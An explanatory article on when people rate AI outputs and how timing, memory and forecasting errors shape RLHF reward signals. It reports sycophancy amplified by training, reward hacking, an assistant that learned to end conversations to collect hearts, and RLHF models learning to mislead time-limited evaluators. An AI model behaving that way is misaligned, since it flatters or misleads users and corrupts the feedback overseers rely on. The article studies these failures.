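# When to ask people to rate AI outputs: immediate, delayed and hindsight feedback

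## When can an AI output be rated, and what changes between those moments?

Companies that build AI assistants collect human judgments of what those assistants write. Paid annotators compare answers under written instructions, and users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Developers use the results to decide whether a new version is better than the old one and to train the next version. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often give this feedback before they have acted on an answer, checked its claims or experienced any consequences. This timing matters whenever an answer's worth depends on later events.

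Take a person who asks an assistant to plan a week's holiday: which towns, in what order, where to stay, what to see. She could rate the itinerary at any of these moments:

- after the first reply, with the draft plan on her screen;
- at the end of the chat, once she has asked for changes;
- a week later, before she has left home;
- after the trip;
- a few minutes after the chat, once she has read a simulated account of the trip, which is a model's guess at how the week would go.

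Her ratings during the chat and at its end are *immediate ratings* because she gives them before acting on the plan. A *delayed rating* comes hours, days or weeks later, whether or not she has learned how things turned out. A *hindsight rating* comes after she has experienced or seen an outcome, however little time has passed. The *outcome* is what happens to her as a result of acting, or not acting, on the itinerary. Her rating after the trip is therefore both delayed and hindsight, while her rating from home a week later is only delayed. If she rates the plan after reading the invented account, that is *simulated hindsight*, because a model made up the outcome.

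### Elapsed time and knowledge of the outcome

| | She does not know the outcome | She knows an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Little time has passed** | She rates the itinerary at the end of the chat | She rates it minutes later, after reading a simulated account of the trip |
| **Much time has passed** | She rates it a week later, before travelling | She rates it after coming home |

Suppose a traveler gives an AI's itinerary five stars at the end of the chat and three after the trip. Between the two ratings, time has passed and she has learned how the trip went. We can't tell from the ratings alone which of these changes caused the drop.

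A rating from the week before departure helps separate the effect of time from the effect of the trip, because time has passed but she hasn't yet travelled. If she had already dropped from five stars to four by then, forgetting or second thoughts probably account for one lost star and the trip for the other, though this split is rough because more time passes during the trip. Comparing only ratings from the end of the chat and the return home cannot separate these effects.

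The top right cell is an odd fit for the holiday example, since no real trip ends within minutes of being planned. In other tasks, the real outcome can come that quickly. A programmer who runs AI-written code learns within seconds whether it works, and a participant in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues revised an evaluation after doing this.

A rater may also know only part of the outcome. Another of their participants used an AI-written itinerary to choose sights and hotels, changed its schedule, and found it less dependable on hotel prices. A traveller can discover a wrong price while booking, long before she knows whether three towns in a week was too many. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for training on simulated hindsight, similarly distinguishes raters who see some of the relevant facts afterwards from raters who see all of them.

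### What changes between one moment and the next

The obvious change is in what she knows. If she rates an itinerary immediately, she has to predict how the trip will go, and much of the information she uses comes from the assistant. After the trip, she no longer has to predict. But she can also learn a good deal before she travels. For example, she may look up the ferry timetable and find that the assistant had the wrong day. Such checks make a delayed rating better informed, even though she hasn't taken the trip yet.

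Her memory of the chat changes too. At the end of the conversation she can see the whole text, but a week later she may be rating what she remembers of it. According to the peak-end rule, that memory reflects the most intense moment and the last one more than the sum of all moments. How much this matters depends on the survey's design. The browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built shows the original request and reply again when it asks for a second rating. An emailed question without that text would rely more on her memory, even if she received it on the same day.

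Her mood and preferences can also change between those moments. She may plan the holiday enthusiastically and rate it a week later after a bad day at work. Or she may want a packed schedule in January but prefer to lie on a beach by June. Neither change reflects the quality of the assistant's reply. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training with human feedback, lists preference drift during and after labelling as a known difficulty. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that strain from the work may also shift what paid annotators prefer. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence on such strain comes from people who label harmful content, with little from people who compare ordinary answers.

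Finally, the set of people who answer changes. Few users give ratings even immediately. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Waiting excludes more people. Someone who disliked the itinerary and bought a guidebook instead can't later rate how the itinerary worked out. The browser extension asked for a second rating only when it detected an email resembling the earlier conversation, such as a booking confirmation, and 71 of the 182 conversations it captured received both ratings. If the average rating is lower after the trip than at the time of the chat, people may have changed their minds, or different people may have answered.

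For much training data, the later moments never occur because the raters don't use the outputs themselves. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces currently generate the datasets for the most popular language models. A paid annotator who compares two holiday itineraries can imagine the trip or read a simulated account of it, but she can't rate the itineraries from experience because she doesn't take the trip.

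### How ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly or prefer to alternatives. It usually starts with pairwise comparison. An annotator sees two itineraries, A and B, written for the same request, and picks the better one. Some interfaces also let her record how strongly she prefers it, though developers often keep only the choice of A or B for training.

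No one can compare every possible pair of itineraries, so developers fit a *reward model*: a model that predicts from past human judgments how highly people would rate a new output. It assigns each output a score, r, and the scores are tied to the comparisons by a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the probability that an annotator chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. Fitting starts from the choices and works back to the scores. If annotators choose A over B three times out of four, the matching scores put A about 1.1 points ahead. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert treats the formula as an approximation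 that worked in early RLHF and is still used.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so if a good mood makes an annotator like both itineraries more, by the same amount, it changes neither her choice nor the reward model. Anything that favours one sort of itinerary over another does affect the result. For example, an annotator reading the plans on a screen may prefer the one that promises empty beaches to the one that mentions the crowds, and a comparison made at that moment trains the reward model on that preference. Thumbs and stars don't cancel out the effect of mood in this way, because people give them to one output at a time.

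The last step is optimisation. The assistant writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for straying from the original model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. A small β allows the training to chase the reward hard. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model alone, generates n outputs for each request and keeps the one with the highest score.

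### The same rating as a measurement and as a target

People can use a rating as a *measurement*, to find out how good an output was, or as a *target*, by training the AI to produce outputs that score higher. Suppose ratings run slightly high for rosy itineraries. An analyst measuring quality gets a slightly wrong estimate, but can allow for the error if they know about it. Training the assistant to raise those same ratings rewards it for writing rosier itineraries.

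This effect can grow quickly as the penalty weight β shrinks. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works from the ideal solution to the maximisation above, which multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the assistant writes a rosy itinerary half the time and a frank one half the time, the two are equally good, and annotators pick the rosy one 55% of the time. The reward gap is then only 0.2. With β at 1, the trained assistant writes the rosy version 55% of the time. With the same annotator preference, it does so 88% of the time with β at 0.1 and 98% of the time with β at 0.05.

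Random errors are less of a problem because they tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate. This happens, for example, when some annotators lean towards the rosy plan and others lean away from it for unrelated reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that averaging does not remove a persistent lean in one direction, even when every annotator works independently. A bias that comes from the moment of rating is likely to be persistent, because everyone who rates at that moment shares it. Adding annotators would then measure the bias more precisely without removing it.

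Shapira and colleagues looked for such leanings in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and compared the average scores. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling selected agreement more often on those questions and less often on the others, so optimisation magnified whichever leaning the reward model already had. The experiment did not study the people whose judgments had trained the reward models.

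Even if the ratings are perfect, optimising against a reward model trained on them can eventually make outputs worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed the curve d × (a − b × d), which peaks at d = a/(2b), where d is the square root of a standard measure of distance from the original model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gold model always chose the output it scored higher, so its labels contained no errors by its own standard, and the smaller models' imperfect fit to those labels was enough to cause the fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes such failures to strong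 optimisation pushing a model towards unusual outputs, of which the reward model saw few examples in training. With real people, the reward model can differ from the ratings, and the ratings can differ from how the holiday goes. Changing when people are asked can only help with the second difference.

Meta's experiment with hearts used the same rating as both a measurement and a training target. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart. It worked well as a measurement. Across ten versions of the assistant, none directly optimised for hearts, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. They then optimised the assistant for this score alongside helpfulness and safety. At the stronger of two settings, users gave 28% more hearts, but the score from a separate helpfulness model fell by 16%, and the share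 of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This happened because users tended to leave a heart as they closed a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average message to receive one, and the optimised assistant began ending conversations that users had not finished.

OpenAI met a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward, which probably amplified the shift, although the company blamed several changes in combination. Trials with a small number of users before the launch had looked good, but they also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so they were poorly suited to catching a fault in those ratings. OpenAI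 withdrew the update within days. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Longer-term signals are harder to use. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to return in their second week. They trained on the hearts rather than on retention, and they caution that a very long-term signal such as retention can be much harder to model from individual replies.

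## What does a rating given on the spot measure?

A traveller who gives an itinerary five stars at the end of a chat is rating both the chat and the trip. She has just had the chat, so she can report whether the plan was clear, whether the tone was pleasant and how much searching it saved her. She hasn't taken the trip yet, so she has to guess how it will go. An immediate rating therefore combines a report with a forecast, which Liang and colleagues formalise as foresight value, and we can't tell from the stars how much each contributed.

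Suppose she could score the chat and the trip separately, each out of ten. She gives the chat with the frank itinerary a 6, because reading about ferry strikes is unpleasant, and expects the trip to be a 7. She gives the chat with the rosy itinerary an 8 and expects the trip to be an 8, so she prefers the rosy plan by 16 to 13. If the frank plan would lead to a 7 trip as expected, but the rosy plan only to a 4, the frank plan was better by 13 to 12. Her scores for the chats were accurate, and the mistake came entirely from her forecast for the rosy trip.

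### When the forecast is reliable

The reliability of an immediate rating depends on both the task and the rater. Rating a joke requires almost no forecasting, because the rater already knows whether it made her laugh. Rating a translation is nearly as easy if she reads both languages. If she reads only the target language, she can judge whether the translation is fluent but has to trust that it is faithful. Similarly, an experienced cook can tell from reading a recipe that it has too much salt, while a beginner finds out by tasting the dish.

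Advice is harder to rate on the spot. Someone who describes a headache and reads that it is probably tension can say whether the explanation was clear and whether it calmed her, but she usually doesn't know enough to say whether it is true. It may take decades to find out whether a recommendation about a pension was good. Whether a draft message to an estranged sister works depends on how the sister reads it, and the user has to predict that from her own one-sided account of the quarrel.

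People often ask for such advice. In Anthropic's study of conversations in which users sought guidance from its assistant, Claude, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Expertise doesn't make immediate ratings fully reliable, since even specialists lowered their ratings of AI-written research ideas after other researchers had carried the ideas out.

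### How people mispredict their own feelings

Part of the forecast concerns facts, such as whether the ferry runs on Tuesdays. Another part concerns how she will feel about the result. Psychologists call this kind of prediction *affective forecasting*. People usually know whether something will feel good or bad, for example that a rejection will hurt and a holiday will please. But they tend to overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, an error known as the impact bias.

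In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) had people interview for a job. One group was told that a single business student would make the decision, the other that a team of students all had to agree. Participants predicted how they would feel immediately after being turned down and ten minutes later. Everyone then received a rejection letter. Ten minutes later, both groups felt much better than they had predicted. People make the same error over longer periods. College students expected that living in a dormitory they didn't want would make them much less happy, but a year later they were about as happy as students in the dormitories everyone wanted.

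Psychologists give several explanations. People don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of bad news and adapt to it. They think about the event and forget what else will be going on in their lives. They also start from how they feel now and adjust too little, so someone in bed with a cold, for example, finds it hard to imagine enjoying a party next month.

That last error matters most for immediate ratings, because it lets the report influence the forecast. If a warm, encouraging reply puts the traveller in a good mood, she may also expect to enjoy the trip more, and the tone of the reply then counts twice. Similarly, if the itinerary draws her attention to a famous viewpoint, she will probably overestimate how much an hour there adds to a week. None of these experiments involved AI outputs, though, so both effects are plausible guesses. The impact bias can also make ratings too low,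 because people exaggerate disappointments too. A traveller may mark a good plan down for a long bus ride that she will have forgotten by dinner.

Comparing two outputs side by side may add another error. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) describes how people who weigh two options together give too much importance to the differences between them. An annotator who sees two itineraries notices that one has the nicer hotel, but the traveller will stay in only one of the hotels and won't have the other to compare it with. If the plan with the nicer hotel also has the worse route, the annotator may choose the wrong plan, and a reward model fitted to such comparisons may favour it too.

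### What immediate ratings do well

An immediate rating is hard to improve on as a report of the interaction, because the text is still on the screen and the rater doesn't have to remember whether the assistant was patient or how many corrections it needed.

Developers can also tell what an immediate rating is about. If a traveller presses thumbs-down on a reply that places Naples in Sicily, they know to look for the fault in that reply. If she instead rated the itinerary after a disappointing two-week trip, she would have to separate its faults from the rain, a rail strike and a quarrel with her husband, and the developers would have to do the same when interpreting her answer.

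Rating an output on the spot takes one click, and there is no need to keep the user's address or write to them later. Few users volunteer a rating even then, and some of those who do would not respond if asked later. Paid annotators are the exception, since their job is to rate every output they receive.

Complaints may be more trustworthy than praise. OpenAI remarks that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". A likely reason is that people complain about things they have already seen, such as a broken link or a refusal, so a complaint relies less on prediction than praise does. For example, someone who gives medical advice a thumbs-up is mostly predicting that it will help.

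### Evaluators with a few minutes to decide

An immediate rating can involve a guess even when it doesn't depend on a future event. An answer about a long text is already right or wrong when the rater reads it, but checking it takes time. If she has only a few minutes, she has to guess whether a proper check would find it wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how training a model affects this guess. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct, then compared the verdicts with the known right answers. The tasks were QuALITY, which asks questions about long passages, and APPS, which consists of programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators but not better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, rose by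 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. The training was not intended to make the models misleading. For QuALITY, the reward was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and choose the better one.

The result is two years old and comes from one training set-up with models of that time, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. Later work has studied the same weakness in other ways. For example, Shapira and colleagues found a leaning towards agreement in reward models in 2026. A fault of this general kind also reached a product with 500 million weekly users in April 2025.

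### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users included changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Automated tests and user trials looked good before launch, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It went with the users, and in its post of 2 May called this the wrong decision.

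OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Fast feedback also helped to expose the failure, once far more people were using the model and the company was looking for problems.

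The expert testers also judged on the spot and knew no more about long-term consequences than the users did, but they still noticed something. That makes it hard to blame the failure on timing alone, as OpenAI nearly did in its first explanation. It also mattered who was judging and what they were looking for. Lambert, writing about the same update in his newsletter Interconnects, suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. A user who asks whether her business idea is brilliant has a stake in the answer. An outside annotator has less of a stake but also knows less about what the user needs. Lambert calls the choice between these two kinds of rater important and understudied.

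A longer-term signal would not necessarily have worked better. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, writes that a candidate for the update, labeled "HH" internally, won its trials because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that this version was too sycophantic. Return visits happen later than a thumbs-up, but people may return to a flattering model for the same reason that they approve of its answers.

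In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment." According to The Decoder, the company judges success by whether people return and feel that they are making progress. HH met the first criterion. The second at least concerns the user's life outside the chat, but it still relies on her own impression, and someone whose flawed business plan has received only praise may well feel that she is making progress.

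### Ratings of conversations that could lead users astray

The largest body of evidence on immediate ratings of personal advice comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, of three kinds:

- *reality distortion*, where the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs;
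- *value judgment distortion*, where the user hands moral judgments over to the AI;
- *action distortion*, where the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for instance by asking for the exact words of a message to a partner.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but it could still often have confused mild with moderate.

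Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of the conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software. Many of these users had asked for a verdict ("am I wrong?") and received a confident one. When Claude risked distorting someone's picture of reality, the subject was most often what another person thought or felt, which neither Claude nor the user could check.

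The ratings come from a separate set of 563,612 interactions, from October 2024 to November 2025, in which users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of these ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the overall rate.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at cases where the transcript suggested the potential had become real. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote and came back saying "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". The thumbs-up rate was well below the baseline where value judgments or actions appeared to have gone wrong in this way, but it stayed above the baseline where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Some of the users with false beliefs had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of a conspiracy theory, and most went on believing it. Acting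 on an output doesn't help a person rate it more accurately if she interprets the consequences through the same false belief.

The regretful users were giving hindsight ratings with a button designed for immediate ones. But the two rates come from different conversations and presumably mostly from different people, so the difference between them doesn't show that users changed their minds after acting.

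The study's definitions also partly determine its results. It counted expressions of regret as a sign that an action had gone wrong, so it selected unhappy users, and their ratings were low. People who sent Claude's message and were glad of it would not have counted. For false beliefs, the signs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which selected happy users. The study therefore can't show what share of people who follow such advice come to regret it.

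The finding about disempowerment potential isn't circular in this way, but it has other weaknesses. Volunteers supplied all the ratings, and Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Subject matter is unlikely to explain the gap, since Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects. Timing may explain part of it, because the published comparison uses the average of all months. Thumbs-up rates averaged about 76% in the first five months of the data and about 83% from June to October 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Even if users were indifferent to disempowerment, the thumbs-up rate for typical conversations from the later months would be three points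 above the overall average.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the preference would carry over into training. They wrote 360 test prompts that tend to draw out disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used best-of-n sampling to pick the replies scored highest by a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so this model did not strongly reproduce the preference in the raw thumbs data, but it also did little to screen out disempowering replies.

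One of their examples shows how debatable the labels can be. A tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both replies advise eating first and then going back to the report. One, which scored 0.84, gives this as an order. The other, which scored −0.14, adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. Sharma and colleagues count the first as disempowering, but a hungry person with a deadline might reasonably prefer it, both at the time and the next day. They allow for this, writing that high ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. A rating given at the end of the chat can't show whether the user will later regret deferring.

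Developers can also train against flattery without waiting for users to mark it down. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations it studied and in 25% of those about relationships. It identified the situations in which Claude was most likely to flatter and built synthetic training conversations from them. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 then had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6.

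## How does memory turn a whole conversation into one rating?

A traveller who rates a single reply can reread it first. If she spends forty minutes and twenty replies on an itinerary, and the assistant then asks her for one to five stars, she can still scroll back, but she has to combine twenty better and worse moments into one number. Psychologists began measuring how people make this kind of overall rating in the early 1990s, mostly with pain and unpleasant films. They found that the ratings depended largely on a few moments and hardly at all on how long the experience lasted.

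Their work separates three quantities:

- *moment-by-moment experience*, which is how good or bad she feels at each point, as she would report it right then;
- its *total*, which adds up all those moments over time;
- *remembered quality*, which is the single judgment she gives when she looks back.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish instant utility (how good an experience is at each moment), total utility (those moments added up over time) and remembered utility (how good the person later judges the whole experience to have been). A rating at the end of a long chat measures remembered quality, even if the user gives it seconds after the last reply.

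There is a strong case for measuring suffering by adding up the pain of each moment. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) illustrates this with a course of painful injections. If you think nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the eighth and ninth, you are adding up moments, so you have to accept that an extra painful moment always makes an episode worse and an extra pleasant one always makes it better. People looking back on an episode often break this rule.

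### The peak-end rule as a formula

The simplest version of the peak-end rule averages the most intense moment and the last one and ignores the rest:

remembered quality ≈ (peak + end) / 2

During an unpleasant episode, someone might rate their discomfort as 2 and then 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The total is 10, and the formula gives (8 + 8) / 2 = 8, because the worst moment was also the last. If a milder moment follows, so that the ratings are 2, 8 and 4, the total rises to 14 but the formula gives (8 + 4) / 2 = 6. The formula therefore predicts that the person will remember the longer episode as less bad, even though it involved more discomfort.

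In an experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, Varey and Kahneman showed people series of discomfort ratings, each supposedly reported every five minutes by someone enduring something like loud drilling. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The peak and the end accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgments, and the length of the episode added only 3%. Forgetting is unlikely to explain this, because people were judging a stranger's ratings from a written series.

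The same arithmetic works for a pleasant experience. Suppose a user rates each of the assistant's replies in a chat from 0 to 10. A steady chat scores 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, for a total of 30 and a remembered quality of 6. An uneven chat scores 3, 3, 9, 3, 8. Its total is 26, but its remembered quality is (9 + 8) / 2 = 8.5, so she should prefer it when she looks back.

This prediction depends on treating the 9 as the peak. That is reasonable if 5 is neutral, because 9 is four points from it and 3 is only two. But a user might remember the bad replies most vividly. If her peak is a 3, the score is (3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5, which puts the steady chat ahead. The formula is easiest to apply to experiences that are pleasant or unpleasant throughout, but a long chat is often a mixture.

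### Cold water, films and colonoscopies

The best-known demonstration is in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993). Thirty-two male students held one hand in moderately painful 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps warmed the water by about one degree. Some students did the long trial first and others did the short one. They all expected a third trial and could choose which of the two to repeat.

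Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial. It contained all the pain of the short one plus half a minute more, so anyone trying to minimize their pain would have chosen the short trial.

The students also used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14 throughout each trial. At 60 seconds they averaged 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. During the long trial's extra half-minute, the average fell by about 2.7. If we treat the reading at 60 seconds as the worst moment, the formula gives 8.4 for the short trial and about 7.0 for the long one.

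It also accounts for most of the exceptions. Eleven students felt little or no relief as the water warmed, so for them the worst and last moments were about equally bad in both trials. Six of them chose the short trial and five the long one. Of the 21 who felt clear relief, 17 chose the long trial. The dial might have drawn attention to the worst and last moments, so Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 participants still chose the longer trial.

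Seventeen of the original 32 students correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, but the students' answers about length had little to do with their choices. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people often remember such information but don't use it. They also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have left a hand in the slowly warming water. For AI ratings, this suggests that showing users the transcript again may not be enough, because they may already know the facts in it and ignore them.

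Fredrickson and Kahneman's film study also tested pleasant experiences. Another 32 students watched clips without a plot, such as penguins diving off a glacier or a medical film of an amputation. Each of the twelve test clips had a short version and a version about three times as long, and each student saw only one version of each clip. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, and after each clip they rated their overall pleasure or displeasure.

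For pleasant clips, the peak and end together correlated at 0.78 with the overall rating, while length correlated at 0.13. For unpleasant clips, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.25, and the peak alone correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.76. Students rated longer unpleasant clips as worse, but they also grew more distressed as those clips went on. Once the analysis held the peak and end constant, length had almost no correlation with the ratings, a pattern called *duration neglect*.

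One clip showed a puppy playing with a flower. Students who watched it for 100 seconds reached a higher peak of pleasure than those who watched for 33 seconds, averaging 2.8 against 1.9 on a slider from −7 to 7. By the end, however, their pleasure had worn off, and they averaged −0.2 against 1.7. They rated the long version slightly lower overall, at 30 out of 100 against 34. The formula predicts this order correctly, giving 1.3 for the long version and 1.8 for the short one.

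In a second study, 96 students ranked the clips at the end of the session, and only half of them knew in advance that they would. For the unpleasant clips, length influenced the rankings of students who hadn't known about half as much as the rankings of those who had. A user who doesn't expect a satisfaction survey may therefore give less weight to a chat's length than one who does.

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones. Patients reported their pain during the procedure and judged the total pain afterwards. Those judgments tracked the pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as especially bad, even though the colonoscopies lasted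 from a few minutes to more than an hour.

Kahneman and colleagues report that the worst and final moments also dominated how the doctors and nurses in the room judged each colonoscopy, even though they didn't see the patient's ratings. If this carries over to chats, having a paid annotator read someone else's conversation would not be enough to prevent the effect.

Nobody controlled how these patients' procedures ended, so those with gentle endings might have had better memories for some other reason. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, removed this problem by assigning endings at random. For about half of 682 patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This is uncomfortable but hurts less than the examination. The patients did not know which group they were in.

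| Average for each group | Usual ending | Milder ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The formula uses the worst and final pain to predict a drop of about 0.45 in remembered discomfort. Patients reported a drop of 0.5, while average pain fell by only 0.2. The match is rough because pain and remembered discomfort were measured on different scales, but it is closer than one might expect from such a crude rule. The trial is weaker evidence that people prefer more pain, because the milder ending added only about a minute on average, and multiplying average pain by average length gives about the same total for both groups.

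The milder ending had a less clear effect on what patients did later. Over roughly five years, 53% of the patients who had it came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' history, their reasons for the examination and its findings.

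### When the rule predicts poorly

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from this literature. The peak and end of an experience correlated at 0.58 with people's overall judgments of it, accounting for about a third of the variation. They predicted overall judgments better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the general trend did. The length of the experience had essentially no effect.

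However, the plain average of all moments predicted about as well. In the colonoscopy trial it did better, with average pain correlating at 0.56 with remembered discomfort, compared with 0.44 for the worst pain and 0.33 for the final pain. The effects of average and peak pain are hard to separate in such data, because a procedure with a very painful moment usually has a high average too. Experiments that add a mild ending are more informative because they change the last moments and leave most of the episode unchanged.

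The evidence fits the view that people remember something close to the average, with extra weight on the peak and the end and little on length. *Mental effort and discomfort*, which tested the rule on a demanding mental task, also fits this account. Average, peak and final discomfort each improved the prediction of what participants remembered, but total discomfort did not predict it.

The order of events affects ratings in ways the formula doesn't predict. In 1998 Ariely found that people rated a series of painful stimuli as worst when the intensities rose (2, 3, 4, 5, 6), less bad when they stayed constant (4, 4, 4, 4, 4), and least bad when they fell (6, 5, 4, 3, 2), although each series adds up to 20. The formula gives 6 for the rising series and 4 for the other two, so it fails to predict that people prefer steady improvement to no change.

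Kemp, Burt and Furneaux reported in 2008 that the peak-end rule was only moderately good at predicting how happy travellers remembered being on holiday. Happiness during the most memorable or unusual 24 hours was a better predictor, and the length of the holiday made almost no difference. The traveller who rates her itinerary after coming home may be rating one memorable or unusual day, which need not have been the best day or the last.

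Ordinary days follow the rule even less. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews the rule's limits before applying it to clinic visits, and cites surveys of three national samples in which people's judgments of a day were best predicted by their average feeling, weighted by how long each part lasted. They largely ignored how the day ended. The paper attributes the difference to intensity, since most of the classic experiments involve strong feelings such as pain. It also cites evidence that the influence of the peak and end fades within a few weeks. Most chats with an assistant are much closer in intensity to an ordinary day than to a painful medical procedure, which is a reason to expect weaker effects than the laboratory studies found.

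Familiarity may also weaken duration neglect. People take duration into account when they judge something they know well, such as their usual commute. Someone who uses an assistant every day knows roughly how long it takes to fix a spreadsheet and may notice when it takes three times as long.

### Ratings of single turns and of whole dialogues

It can be unclear whether a conversation has ended, and Fredrickson found in 1991 that people's beliefs about this affect how they judge the whole. In her experiment, as summarised by Fredrickson and Kahneman, people talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions and later watched recordings to report how they had felt. Some believed they were finished after the third session, while others expected to continue on another day. Feelings during the last session closely matched people's view of the whole relationship only among those who believed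 they were finished.

The last reply in a chat is therefore an ending only if the user thinks of it as one. She may close the window tonight and continue the same conversation in the morning. A "How was this conversation?" pop-up could make her think of the conversation as over when she otherwise wouldn't, although nobody appears to have tested this.

A good ending can outweigh a bad middle. Carmon and Kahneman had people wait in a simulated queue on a computer and report their satisfaction as they waited. Some were dissatisfied for most of the wait but described the whole experience as satisfying after the line sped up at the end. How people felt in the last few seconds was a good predictor of their overall verdict. Kahneman and colleagues also suggest that people discount earlier optimism if the episode finally disappoints them.

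Testing whether conversations with machines work like this requires ratings of both the single turns and the whole dialogue. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), paid workers rated a chatbot's replies turn by turn and gave the conversation a final score. A regression, which estimates how much each turn contributes to the final score, generally gave later turns larger weights. The paper suggests that workers may remember recent turns more strongly.

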